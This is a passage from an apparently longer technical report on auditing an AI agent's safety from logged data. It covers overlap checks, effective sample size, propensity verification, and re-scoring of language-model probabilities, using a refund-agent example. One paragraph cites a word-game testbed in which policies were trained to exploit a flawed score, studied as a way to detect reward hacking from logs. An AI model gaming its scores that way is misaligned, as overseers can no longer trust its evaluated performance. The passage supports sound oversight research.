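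**Stable environment.** Baheri and Wei claim that their certificate still holds when the agent changes, provided that the environment, interface, permissions, abstraction and notion of harm stay the same. Huang's requirements are stricter because they apply to a particular agent. A new model, prompt or set of tools makes a new system, and old evidence does not automatically transfer to it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends attaching each assumption to the claim it supports, so that when something changes, the operator can see which claims are no longer supported.

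The environment may also react to the new agent. Baheri and Wei assume that it does not, which is reasonable for a file system, where a command to delete a file has the same effect whoever issues it. But more refund customers may send fraudulent requests once they learn that the company approves every request automatically. This would not appear in the old log, because the old system sent a third of requests to a human. An auditor can partially test stability within the log by comparing early months with later ones. Stability after signing is always assumed, and the certificate should list the changes that would invalidate it.

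## Checking and reporting overlap

An auditor can check overlap before looking at outcomes, because it depends on what the old system could have done, regardless of what harm followed. Overlap in logged contexts is verifiable if the old system's propensities are known, and partially testable if someone had to estimate them. Overlap in contexts that only the new agent would reach is assumed, unless the auditor can bound how often the agent reaches them.

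### Three sub-claims

If the old system chose at random by a known rule, the auditor can go through the logged contexts and compute the share of the new agent's behaviour that had no chance of appearing in the log:

$$\hat u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid x_i)=0} \pi(a \mid x_i).$$

A result of zero verifies overlap at the logged contexts if the propensities are correct. Computing the sum requires the old system's probability for every action the new agent might take, but logs usually contain only the propensity of the chosen action. If there are only two actions, the auditor can find the other probability by subtraction, but with thirty tools the auditor needs the old system's code or its full list of probabilities. In the refund case, the operator reports a probability of 0.66 for automatic approval on every request, so $\hat u$ is zero.

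Contexts from the same stream that are missing from the log by chance are a small worry. If 10,000 independent contexts all have support, then with 95% confidence less than 0.03% of the whole stream lacks it. The formula is the same one that bounds a violation rate when no violations are observed.

If the old system was a person or a model that no longer exists, the auditor has to estimate the propensities from the log. Matsson and Johansson (2021) point out in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* that the extent of overlap is then unknown too. Computing $\hat u$ from the estimated propensities does not help much. Logistic regression, a common way to estimate them, never gives a probability of exactly zero, so $\hat u$ would be zero whatever the old system did.

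Counting logged actions gives better evidence. The auditor sorts the logged contexts into groups, such as refund size by country, and checks each group for at least one record of the action the new agent would take, such as approval. A group with no such record looks unsupported. But a group with some approvals can still contain a smaller set of requests that had no chance of approval, so when propensities are estimated, overlap is at best partially tested. The groups also have to be large enough. At an approval rate of 66%, a group of three requests has no approvals about 4% of the time by chance, so about eight of 200 such groups would wrongly look unsupported. With eight requests in each group, the chance of even one false alarm among the 200 is under 4%.

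Good results on other measures do not make up for missing propensities. In *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, Shekhar and Howard (2026) evaluated a pricing rule for online advertising auctions on old logs. They estimated a 47.7% gain in yield, with a cautious lower figure of 45.8%. Four simpler decision procedures would have led to a launch on that evidence. Shekhar and Howard recommended an online test instead, partly because they did not have the real propensities.

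An agent that acts several times can reach contexts the old system never produced. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, give the example of a gate that refuses a risky tool call and lets the agent try again. If the old system had no such gate, its log contains no refusals and so no evidence of what the agent does after one. Overlap in those contexts is therefore assumed. A single refund decision creates no such contexts. New kinds of customers may still appear, but the certificate covers that under the stability of the environment.

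### What the diagnostics miss

Overlap can hold and still be too thin to use. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, distinguish structural violations, where the probability of an action is zero, from practical ones, where it is positive but so small that few or no records of the action exist. The most common diagnostic, the effective sample size (ESS), is aimed at practical violations. With $w_i$ as the importance weight of record $i$,

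$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision as the weighted log. In the refund log, 6,600 records each have a weight of 1.52 and the rest have zero, so the ESS is 6,600.

A second log, from a system with a hard rule, shows what the ESS can miss. The system never automatically approved a refund above $500, and 300 of its 10,000 requests were above that amount. It automatically approved the other 9,700 with probability 0.68, which gives 6,596 approvals. The table compares the two logs, where $m_g$ is the number of automatic approvals in group $g$.

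| Diagnostic | Formula | Refund log | Log with the $500 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective sample size | $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$ | 6,600 | 6,596 |
| Largest weight | $\max_i w_i$ | 1.52 | 1.47 |
| Share without support | $\hat u$ | 0% | 3% |
| Coverage of refunds above $500 | $m_g$ of $n_g$ requests | about 198 of 300 | 0 of 300 |

The ESS is practically the same and the largest weight is slightly better, although the second log contains no evidence about 3% of the new agent's decisions. If all of those went wrong, they would use up the whole harm limit. Matsson and Johansson explain that this gap cannot be seen in the weights because only logged actions have weights, and an action with no chance of being chosen is never logged. The average weight, which should be 1, does fall to 0.97 here, but if the gap were 0.5%, the drop would be too small to tell from chance.

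The largest weight is still worth reporting, because dividing it by the number of records shows how far one more harmful record could move the estimate. In the refund log, that is 0.015 percentage points. The auditor should compute the largest weight using the new agent's action in every logged context, including those where the old system took a different action. If the new agent always takes the same action in a given context, the weight there is 1 divided by the old system's probability of that action. Under the $500 rule, that probability is zero in some contexts, so the calculation would fail with a division by zero and reveal the missing overlap.

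Both $\hat u$ and the counts by group reveal the gap in the second log, but both have weaknesses. $\hat u$ depends on accurate propensities, and an auditor who used the average approval rate for every request would get $\hat u = 0$ despite the gap. The counts depend on the choice of groups and can't separate requests by a feature that the log does not contain.

Groups are most useful when an expert can recognise them. Matsson and Johansson re-examined treatment policies for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using hospital records. With most ways of estimating the doctors' propensities, a policy of giving no drugs appeared to do better than the doctors. That result is not credible, but the total estimate doesn't show where it goes wrong. They therefore modelled the doctors' decisions by similarity to ten real patient histories, which the algorithm picked from the data. A clinician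 can read those ten cases and see which kinds of patient a proposed policy would treat differently from normal practice.

### Long runs

As the earlier sixteen-step example showed, few long runs match the new agent at every step. If the agent always takes the same action in a given context and the old system matches it with probability $m$ per step, a log of $n$ runs of $T$ steps keeps on average

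$$n\,m^{T}$$

runs. Over 20 steps, a match probability of 0.9 keeps about 1,216 of 10,000 runs. A match probability of 0.7 keeps about 8. The matching runs all have the same weight, so these are also the effective sample sizes.

Both logs satisfy overlap, since 0.7 and 0.9 are both positive. Yet if none of the matching runs were harmful, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate would be about 0.25% for the log with 1,216 matching runs and 31% for the log with 8. Bringing that bound down to 3% would take at least 99 matching runs, none of them harmful, which at a match probability of 0.7 would require a log of about 124,000 runs. A certificate that listed overlap as verified without reporting the ESS would not show this difference.

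Zhao and colleagues prove that as runs get longer, the share in which the old and new rules agree throughout can fall but never rise. *Causal Judge Evaluation* has a similar result for generated text, where every token is a choice and coverage falls exponentially with length.

### How well the diagnostics predict error

In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) tested whether such diagnostics predict how wrong an estimate is. In top-k allocation, an organisation scores its customers or patients and gives an offer or treatment to a fixed top fraction. The target policy is deterministic, as in the refund case. Li built logs from five datasets, using logging policies that agreed with the target to different degrees, and compared inverse-propensity estimates with reference values in 540 cells, each combining a dataset, a candidate policy, a budget and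 a way of logging.

The rank correlation with the actual error was −0.41 for the ESS, +0.42 for a measure of missing support and +0.35 for the largest weight. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean that the diagnostic ranked the cells perfectly by error, so these diagnostics gave some indication of error, but not a great deal. They were better at identifying bad cases as a group than at ranking individual cells. In a separate set of simulations, 52% of the cells that Li's cut-offs flagged had estimates that were off by more than 10%, compared with 7% of the other cells.

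Those figures come from comparing many logs, but an auditor has only one. When Li ranked different targets on a single log, the median correlation between ESS and error shrank to −0.11, and the correlation had the right sign in only 58% of 450 logs. The cut-offs also did not carry over to larger datasets. Li recommends using the diagnostics to decide which log to collect or buy, and warns against treating them as a certificate. Li kept every propensity at 0.02 or above, so the results cover thin overlap but not actions with no support at all.

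Estimated propensities worsened the results more than anything else Li tried. The share of cells with an error above 10% rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the propensity model. With exact propensities, the ESS ranked a failing cell as riskier than a sound one 85% of the time. With a single average rate in their place, it did so only 5% of the time, far worse than guessing. This is because the ESS then reduces to the share of records that match the target, and in Li's logs that share was highest where the true propensities were most extreme.

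This matters in the refund case because 0.66 is also the overall approval rate. An ESS of 6,600 is good news if the old system drew at random with that probability for each request, but it is only a count of approvals if somebody got 0.66 by dividing 6,600 approvals by 10,000 requests.

A low ESS does not mean that an agent is harmful, because the formula measures distance from the old system, whether the agent is better or worse. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small word-game experiment with exact action probabilities. Every policy trained to exploit a flawed score had an ESS of 0.00 as a fraction of the log, but the best honest improvement had only 0.03. The author calls the work exploratory, and it used a single random seed.

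*Causal Judge Evaluation* is usually cited as evidence that a high ESS does not guarantee reliable estimates. The paper reweighted one language model's answers to 4,961 prompts to rank five model configurations. The weighted estimates ordered pairs of configurations correctly 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet the ESS was between 82% and 95% for the three configurations that really differed from the logging model.

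The paper reports those percentages for smoothed weights. Before smoothing, the raw ESS for the same three configurations was between 0.4% and 0.7%, a clear warning of poor overlap. Smoothing raises the ESS almost by definition because it makes the weights more equal, but it cannot add answers that the logging model never wrote. A fourth configuration differed from the logging model only in its random seed, so its ESS should have been 100%. Its raw ESS was 26%, so the propensities were also wrong.

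The paper attributes the failure to poor coverage and proposes a different diagnostic. It marks out the region where the new model places 90% of its own answers and measures what share of the logged answers falls inside. The three configurations scored between 19% and 49%, and the paper advises against relying on logs below 70%. Its formula for the smallest achievable standard error contains the factor

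$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is that share. This comes to about 2.1 for the configuration with 19% coverage and 1.3 for the one with 49%. The paper's overall efficiency factors for the two are 24 and 61, so the configuration with better coverage did worse. If those factors follow the formula, most of the loss comes from its other term, which depends on how uneven the weights are inside the region. The raw ESS measures much the same thing. The paper itself says that it cannot cleanly separate poor coverage from bad propensities.

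A certificate should therefore report the raw ESS, calculated before any weights are smoothed or capped. If the raw ESS is low, the confidence bound may also be unreliable. In the cells that Li's cut-offs flagged, nominal 95% intervals contained the reference value only 89% of the time. A bound that does not rely on a normal approximation is safer in such cases.

### An allowance for behaviour without support

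Where support is missing altogether, the auditor can still limit the damage. The harm rate splits into a part the log covers and a part it does not:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid X)>0} \pi(a \mid X)\,Y(a)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid X)=0} \pi(a \mid X)\,Y(a)\Big].$$

The weighted average estimates the first part without needing overlap. In the second part, $Y(a)$ is at most 1, because a case is either harmful or not. Replacing it with 1 gives

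$$V(\pi) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid X)>0} \pi(a \mid X)\,Y(a)\Big] + u, \qquad u = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\mu(a \mid X)=0} \pi(a \mid X)\Big].$$

Unsupported actions add at most their share of the agent's behaviour to the harm rate. A smaller allowance is safe only with further assumptions, because the log would look the same if every unsupported action were harmful.

Suppose the new agent can also pay refunds by instant bank transfer, a tool the old system never used, and a counter in the payment software stops it from using the tool on more than 0.5% of requests. The auditor computes the bound of 1.89% as though the agent paid every refund in the ordinary way, then adds 0.5 percentage points for the transfers. This gives 2.39%, still below the 3% limit. The confidence stays at 95% because the software enforces the cap, so the auditor doesn't have to estimate it. Without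 a cap, the auditor would have to estimate the share of transfers by running the new agent on the logged requests with payments switched off. If it chose a transfer for 50 of the 10,000 requests, counting those 50 as harmful in the average would give a bound of 2.42%.

Susmann and colleagues prove the same result for the difference between two treatments and extend it to practical violations of overlap. They pick a threshold, treat every case with a propensity below it as unsupported, and apply the worst-case allowance to those cases too. This can be worthwhile. If 40 of the 10,000 refund requests had only a 1% chance of automatic approval, one harmful approval among them would have a weight of 100 and raise the estimate by one percentage point. Treating all 40 as harmful would add only 0.4 points. An auditor who tries several thresholds and reports the best result needs a method that accounts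 for the search, and Susmann and colleagues provide one.

The allowance grows quickly with the length of a run. An agent that uses an unsupported tool with probability 0.5% at each of 20 steps does so at least once in about 9.5% of runs. The logs may not cover anything that happens after that point, so the allowance is 9.5 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues reduce it by collecting a little new evidence. They replay the old and new rules on each logged run up to the first step where the two differ. If the rules never differ, the log already contains the outcome. If the new rule stops the run, the outcome follows from a value declared in advance for stopped runs. Only runs that continue differently need the worst-case allowance, and for these Zhao and colleagues restore a saved copy of the sandbox and run the agent from there.

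In one test, a log of 7,200 runs was not enough to accept or reject either of two retry gates. Rerunning only the blocked runs led to the same decisions as a live test and used half as many agent calls. Rerunning requires faithful saved copies of the runs. If restoring a run changes the probability of any later event by at most $\gamma$, the harm estimate can be wrong by up to $\gamma$ times the share of runs that continue differently.

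Assumptions can shrink the allowance too. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses the same split into covered and uncovered parts, and bounds the uncovered part by assuming, for example, that similar contexts have similar outcomes. If the refund auditor assumed that instant transfers are at most five times as harmful as ordinary approvals, the allowance would fall from 0.5 points to about 0.05. But the log contains no transfers to support the factor of five, so the certificate would have to report it as an assumed condition. The assumption is not worth making, because 2.39% already passes without it.

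### Trimming

The more common remedy is trimming, or leaving out the cases where overlap is poor. Tamano notes that this usually changes the population the result describes. That defeats the purpose if the unsupported cases are the ones of interest, as they often are in a safety certificate.

In the refund case, trimming away the instant transfers would give a valid bound of about 1.90% for the remaining 99.5% of requests. If the cap on transfers were 2%, the trimmed bound would rise only to 1.93%, and the certificate would seem to pass easily. But with the allowance, the bound for all requests would be 3.89%, and the certificate would fail. A trimmed certificate must therefore name the excluded cases and their share in the same sentence as the bound. Susmann and colleagues add that the trimmed population can be hard to describe when it depends on many variables. For example, an operator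 could not tell from "requests with an estimated propensity above 0.05" which requests the certificate covers.

Some analysts trim weights instead of cases, for instance by capping every weight at 20. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) shows that trimming weights reduces variance but introduces bias, and computes worst-case bounds on that bias under stated assumptions. Capping, like a gap in overlap, can only lower the estimated harm rate and make the agent look safer. An auditor who caps weights should report the cap and add an allowance for the bias.

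### The overlap entry

If the auditor also sorted the requests into 200 groups and found approvals in all of them, the entry for the refund agent with instant transfers could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On all but at most 0.5% of requests, the old system had a positive chance of taking the new agent's action. |
| Logged requests | Verified by computation for all 10,000, if the recorded propensity of 0.66 is correct (see logging correctness). |
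| Known gap | Instant transfers, which the old system never made. A software cap limits them to 0.5% of requests. Cap verified by the auditor's test of the counter. |
| Requests of a kind absent from the log | Assumed (untestable from this log). |
| Diagnostics | Effective sample size 6,600 of 10,000 and largest weight 1.52, both for ordinary approvals and from raw weights. |
| Coverage by group | 200 groups by refund size, country and account age. Each has at least eight requests and at least one automatic approval. Smaller gaps within a group would escape this check. |
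| Trimming and capping of weights | None. The bound covers all requests. |
| Allowance | 0.5 percentage points, counting every instant transfer as harmful. |
| 95% upper bound on harm | 1.89% before the allowance, 2.39% after it. Limit: 3%. |
| Invalid if | The operator raises or removes the cap, or gives the agent another new tool. |

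## Checking the log and its propensities

The overlap entry for the refund agent relies on the operator's log and on a propensity of 0.66 that the operator supplied. Both fall under logging correctness, whose sub-claims need different evidence. The sub-claims about records, actions and outcomes concern events, which often leave traces outside the log. Propensities take the most work to check because they describe what the old system might have done, which no outside record shows.

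| Sub-claim | Evidence that can verify it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every case has a record | Match with a list that the operator cannot edit | Cases missing from both |
| Contexts and actions are correct | Match with the inputs as received and the effects as they happened | Fields that exist only in the log |
| Outcomes are correct | New investigation of a random sample | Errors too rare for the sample, and harm not yet visible |
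| Propensities are correct | Replay of each random draw, or re-scoring with the frozen model | With re-scoring, anything that changed the action after the draw |

### Missing records

Suppose the company's web host keeps its own list of submitted refund forms. The list has 10,020 requests and the log has 10,000. The claim that every request has a record is false, so the auditor cannot use it. But if the host's list is complete, the auditor can verify the weaker claim that exactly 20 requests are missing from the log, and use that claim in the certificate with an allowance for them.

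The auditor counts all 20 requests as automatic refunds, because none appears in the support desk's list of referred cases, and as harmful, because nobody labelled their outcomes. Every request has the same propensity, so the weighted estimate is the harmful share of automatic refunds. It rises from 108 of 6,600 (1.64%) to 128 of 6,620 (1.93%), and the 95% upper bound rises from 1.89% to 2.21%. The 20 requests are 0.2% of the total but add 0.3 percentage points to the estimate, because each has a weight of 1.52, like any other automatic refund. Investigating them could lower these figures but not raise them.

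Assuming the worst about every missing record is reasonable because records are often not lost at random. For example, a refund that crashes the payment software may be both unusual and unlogged. *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback* (London and Joachims, 2022) lists non-random losses among the causes of wrong propensities, since an action then appears in the log less often than the system took it. In the refund case, 71 missing harmful refunds would be enough to push the bound past 3%.

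Tamper-evident storage can show that records have not changed since they were written, but it cannot reveal events that nobody recorded. In a common design, each record has a short code computed from its contents and the previous record's code. Changing an old record changes every later code, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest code can detect the edit. An auditor who receives the codes every month can verify that nobody has since altered or deleted the records they cover. The codes offer little protection if only the operator holds them, because the operator could edit a record and recompute them all.

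### Contexts, actions and outcomes

The auditor can verify whatever the customer typed against the web host's copies of the forms. Other parts of the context come from the company's own databases, and a common fault is that the log contains a value that changed after the decision. If the export looks up each account's fraud flag on the day of the audit, the log will contain flags that the old system never received. A dated backup of the database would reveal this. For a language-model agent, the context is everything the model received, including its instructions and every tool result, so the auditor needs the full input, not a summary.

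Bank statements can verify that the company paid each logged automatic refund, and the support desk's list can verify that the other 3,400 requests went to a human. When software can change a model's output before the action, as in the run where it replaced a garbage can with a cabinet, the log should contain both the output and the action.

To check outcomes, the auditor can reinvestigate a random sample, as in the earlier example with 300 labels. That example gave a bound of 2.95% but assumed a complete log. If the 20 missing requests are also counted, up to 193 of 6,620 automatic refunds could be harmful, and the bound would be 3.26%. The bound stays under the limit with either allowance alone but exceeds it with both.

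A larger sample solves this. If the auditor investigates 1,500 of the "harmless" labels and finds no errors, at most about 0.2% of all the "harmless" labels, or 13 refunds, are wrong. The total is then 141 of 6,620 and the bound is 2.42%, again with 90% confidence.

A developer's statement does not raise the level of any of these sub-claims, because a developer who believes the log is complete will say so even if it isn't. A sub-claim that relies only on such a statement is therefore assumed. Statements are still worth collecting, since often only the developer knows which filters, retries and model versions were in use. Specific statements are the most useful. An auditor can check "the old system never retried a request" against server records, but "the log is accurate" is too vague to check. The certificate should name who made each statement that nobody could check.

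### How a language model's recorded probabilities go wrong

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole text. This can differ from the action's propensity, which is the real chance of the action, for several reasons.

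Sampling temperature is one setting that can make a logged propensity wrong. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.66 and "refer" 0.34. At a temperature of 0.5, the server squares both numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, so it approves with probability 0.79. A log that records the model's 0.66 therefore has the wrong propensity.

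Truncation can also create a gap in overlap that the model's original probabilities don't show. With top-p sampling, the server keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 0.9 and the model gives three tools probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the server never picks the third tool and picks the other two with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.26. An auditor who saw only the original probabilities would conclude that the third tool had a 5% chance.

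Retries and filters act after the draw, so they can make an action's real probability differ from the recorded one. If the model writes an invalid command 20% of the time and the software asks again until the command is valid, a valid command with a recorded probability of 0.48 has a real probability of 0.48/0.8, or 0.60. A filter that blocks certain actions raises the probability of the rest in the same way and lowers that of the blocked actions to zero. With enough such steps, there may be no usable propensity. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) describe advertising systems at Meta where caching, filters and business rules act after the ranking model, and where propensities are "typically neither logged nor well-defined". They instead predict outcomes with a model, and use live tests for candidates that differ too much from the logs. An operator in that position cannot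 supply a log for the kind of certificate described here.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists the remedies for several of these faults. The server should report the distribution it actually sampled from. It should also pass on the tokens themselves, because converting text back into tokens can produce a different sequence. The paper is about training, where one program generates text and another recomputes its probabilities, but an auditor who re-scores a log has the same problem.

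They also show how to separate the effect of a changed model version from numerical differences between programs. Let $q$ be the probability that the server used, $p_{\text{served}}$ the re-scored probability under the version that was serving, and $p_{\text{later}}$ the re-scored probability under a later version. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{later}}}{q} = \log\frac{p_{\text{later}}}{p_{\text{served}}} + \log\frac{p_{\text{served}}}{q}.$$

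The middle term comes from the version change and the last one from numerical differences. In the experiments, the numerical part stayed roughly constant during training, while the version part grew with the updates. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, eleven updates brought the effective sample size of the weights between the two versions below half. Re-scoring with a neighbouring version is therefore risky. Each record should name the exact version, and the operator should archive that version. If a provider has withdrawn the version, nobody can re-score the log.

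### Re-scoring with the frozen model

To re-score a log, the auditor gives the archived model each recorded context, computes the probability of each recorded token under the original settings, multiplies these probabilities, and compares the product with the logged propensity. Even with the right version and settings, the two values usually differ slightly. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences to the order of summation, the numerical precision and the low-level programs that do the arithmetic. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) adds that serving software often stores intermediate results at lower precision than training software does.

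Recent measurements show small average differences with a few large exceptions. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) compared vLLM, a widely used serving program, with training software and found that the natural logarithm of the probability differed by an average of 0.0008 per token. That is negligible for a decision of a few tokens, but over 1,000 tokens the differences add up to about 0.8, a factor of 2.2 in probability.

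*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) also found a small average difference between the two kinds of software, but for some tokens the log-probabilities differed by about 1, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. In one example, the server continued "The problem states" with "that", while the re-scoring software ranked a colon and a line break higher. The server was set to always take its most probable token, and under that setting the re-scoring software would give the logged sentence a probability of zero.

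These differences are avoidable. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes modified arithmetic routines that gave exactly the same probabilities in both programs, and the serving program in the zero-mismatch study has the same property. This helps an auditor only if the operator was already using such software when the log was made. Ordinary servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of summation, so even the operator may be unable to reproduce an old probability exactly.

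The best record is therefore the probability the server stored when it made the draw, with re-scoring as a check. A wrong temperature or version would usually make the stored and re-scored values differ by far more than rounding does. For short outputs, agreement on a random sample can verify the recorded token probabilities to within a stated tolerance, but it cannot rule out a filter that acted later.

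Re-scoring also measures the wrong quantity when many different texts lead to the same action. A model that writes a paragraph of reasoning before "approve" could have written many other paragraphs with the same ending, each with a tiny probability. The propensity of approval is the sum of the probabilities of all these texts. The auditor can estimate it by running the frozen model repeatedly on the recorded context, with payments switched off, and calculating the share of runs that end in approval. If the true probability is 0.66, 100 runs give an estimate accurate to within about 9 percentage points.

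### Tests that use only the log

Simpler systems allow a more direct check. In *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014), Li, Chen and colleagues worked with 15 million result pages from a commercial search engine and found that verifying propensities was one of the most critical steps. They suggest storing the seed of every random draw, the number that determines the random generator's output. An auditor with the seeds and the original code can repeat each draw and check that it gives the logged action.

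Without seeds or a frozen model, the auditor has to use statistical tests. The arithmetic mean test compares how often an action occurs in the log with how often it should occur according to the propensities. The harmonic mean test uses the fact that, for any action $a^*$ with correct propensity $p(a^* \mid x)$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}\{A=a^*\}}{p(a^* \mid X)} + \frac{\mathbf{1}\{A\neq a^*\}}{1-p(a^* \mid X)}\right] = 2,$$

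where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues warn that these tests detect only some data problems.

London and Joachims proposed the mean-weight test, which needs only the propensity of the action actually taken. If the propensities are correct and overlap holds, the average importance weight should be close to 1 for any target policy. Writing $p$ for the recorded propensity and $\mu$ for the real one, as before,

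$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(A \mid X)}{p(A \mid X)}\right] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\,\frac{\mu(a \mid X)}{p(a \mid X)}\Big],$$

which is 1 when $p = \mu$.

Suppose the operator had recorded a propensity of 0.80 for automatic approval when the true rate was 0.66. The estimated harm rate would fall from 1.64% to 1.35%. All three tests would detect this error. The log of 10,000 records would contain 6,600 approvals instead of the expected 8,000, the harmonic mean test would give 2.53 instead of 2, and the mean weight would be 0.66/0.80, or 0.825, which is about 30 standard errors below 1.

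Now suppose the operator recorded 0.80 for half of the requests and 0.562 for the other half, while the true rate was 0.66 in both. The mean weight for the new agent is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.66}{0.80} + \frac{0.66}{0.562}\right) \approx 1.00,$$

so the test passes. If all the harmful refunds were in the half with 0.80, the estimate would again be 1.35%. A test within each half detects the problem, with mean weights of 0.825 and 1.17. So does a test on the whole log for a policy that always refers, which gives 1.24.

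London and Joachims recommend running the test once for each action, using a policy that always picks that action. In their three-action example, the recorded propensities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and the true ones are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. A policy that chooses uniformly has a mean weight of exactly 1, but a policy that always picks the first action has a mean weight of 0.5. Testing only the new agent's own policy is weakest when the agent closely resembles the old system, because its weights are then all near 1 whether or not the recorded propensities are right.

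Running more tests produces more false alarms. With thirty tools and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 26%, so the auditor should set a stricter threshold for each test. The tests can still miss an action that was unavailable in only a small share of records. In London and Joachims's simulations with ten actions and 100,000 records, the tests reliably detected when the rarest action was unavailable in 10% of records, but were less reliable for smaller shares.

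Zenati, Bietti and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions*, object that there is no precise guideline for how far the mean weight may stray from 1. The standard error provides one. For the refund log it is 0.0072, so a two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an average error of about 2%, or 2.8 standard errors. The test cannot replace the search for missing records, because about 370 automatic refunds would have to be missing before the mean weight fell by 2%, whereas 71 would already be too many if they were harmful.

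### Errors that cancel out

A threshold for the average error does not settle whether the certificate is safe. London and Joachims give the bias that wrong propensities cause, which in the notation used here is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(\pi)] - V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid X)\,Y(a)\Big(\frac{\mu(a \mid X)}{p(a \mid X)} - 1\Big)\Big].$$

The mean-weight test measures the same expression with every $Y(a)$ replaced by 1. It averages the error over all requests, but only the error on harmful ones affects the certificate.

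In the earlier example, 52% of requests had a 90% chance of automatic approval and the rest had a 40% chance, but the log records 0.66 for all of them. The arithmetic, harmonic and mean-weight tests all pass for both actions. If the 108 harmful refunds all came from the group with the 40% chance, the correct estimate would be 2.7% and the upper bound 3.1%, which is above the limit. Only a test within groups could detect this error, and it would need the log to contain the feature that separates the two groups.

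In the refund log, the mean weight is exactly 1, because 6,600 approvals divided by 0.66 is 10,000, the size of the log. Real random draws with probability 0.66 would produce exactly 6,600 approvals in fewer than one log in a hundred, so somebody more likely calculated 0.66 from the log itself. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the mean weight is then 1 whatever determined each decision, so these tests cannot detect hidden confounding.

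The auditor can still test within groups by comparing 0.66 with the approval rate in each of the 200 groups from the overlap check. A chi-squared test combines the results by adding up the squared deviations. With 10,000 requests, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a typical deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

Whether that is enough depends on how the harm is spread across requests. The bound of 2.42% would rise to 3% if the true approval probability for the harmful refunds were 0.53 instead of 0.66. The group test would probably detect such an error if it affected 10% of requests. If it affected fewer than about 4%, the test would be more likely to miss it than detect it, and fraud could easily be that concentrated. The certificate should therefore print 0.53 next to the test result.

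### When someone has to reconstruct the propensities

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* gives an example of reconstructing propensities that were not logged. Seven students used a health coach built on a language model and rated 280 of its 350 turns. The researchers then trained classifiers to estimate the propensities from features of the turn and the user. One classifier predicted which tool the coach would use, if any, and another predicted whether its answer would be concise or detailed.

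The study measured the classifiers' expected calibration error, which is the average gap, across groups of similar predictions, between the average predicted probability and how often the event happened. The error was 0.050 for style and 0.157 for tools, so the predicted probabilities for tools were off by about 16 percentage points on average. If the true propensity in the refund case were that far below 0.66, at 0.503, the estimated harm rate would be 2.15% instead of 1.64%. The study also multiplies the two predictions, which assumes that the coach chose tool and style independently given the recorded features.

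The propensities could have been wrong even if the calibration error had been low. A prediction of 0.66 for every refund request is perfectly calibrated if 66% of requests were approved, even if the true chances were 90% for some requests and 40% for others.

Some outcomes were also missing, because users left 20% of turns unrated. A model could partly predict which ones, so the missing ratings were not random. The researchers corrected for this with another estimated probability.

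The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It declines to claim an unbiased value for whole conversations, and it notes that reconstructed propensities with moderate calibration can bias the results and that seven users are too few for firm statistical conclusions. It also claims that the method is stable enough to guide further development without new user trials. That seems generous, since the 95% interval for the best-scoring policy ran from 0.001 to 0.524. A certificate would need much stronger evidence, and propensities reconstructed in this way are at best partially tested.

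### The log entry

For the refund agent, suppose that the old system's code and seeds no longer exist, that the contexts and actions matched the outside records, and that the group test passed. The allowance for instant transfers belongs under overlap, so the entry omits it and could read as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Overall level | Partially tested, the lowest level among the sub-claims. |
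| Completeness | Verified that 20 of 10,020 requests are missing, by matching the log with the web host's list. All 20 counted as automatic and harmful. |
| Contexts | Verified against the web host's copies of the forms and a dated backup of the account database. |
| Actions | Verified against bank statements and the support desk's list of referred cases. |
| Outcomes | Verified with 95% confidence that at most 0.2% of "harmless" labels are wrong. The auditor investigated 1,500 at random and found no errors. |
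| Propensities | Partially tested. The operator supplied the figure of 0.66, possibly calculated from the log. Approval rates in 200 groups are consistent with it. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a typical deviation of 3.5 percentage points. |
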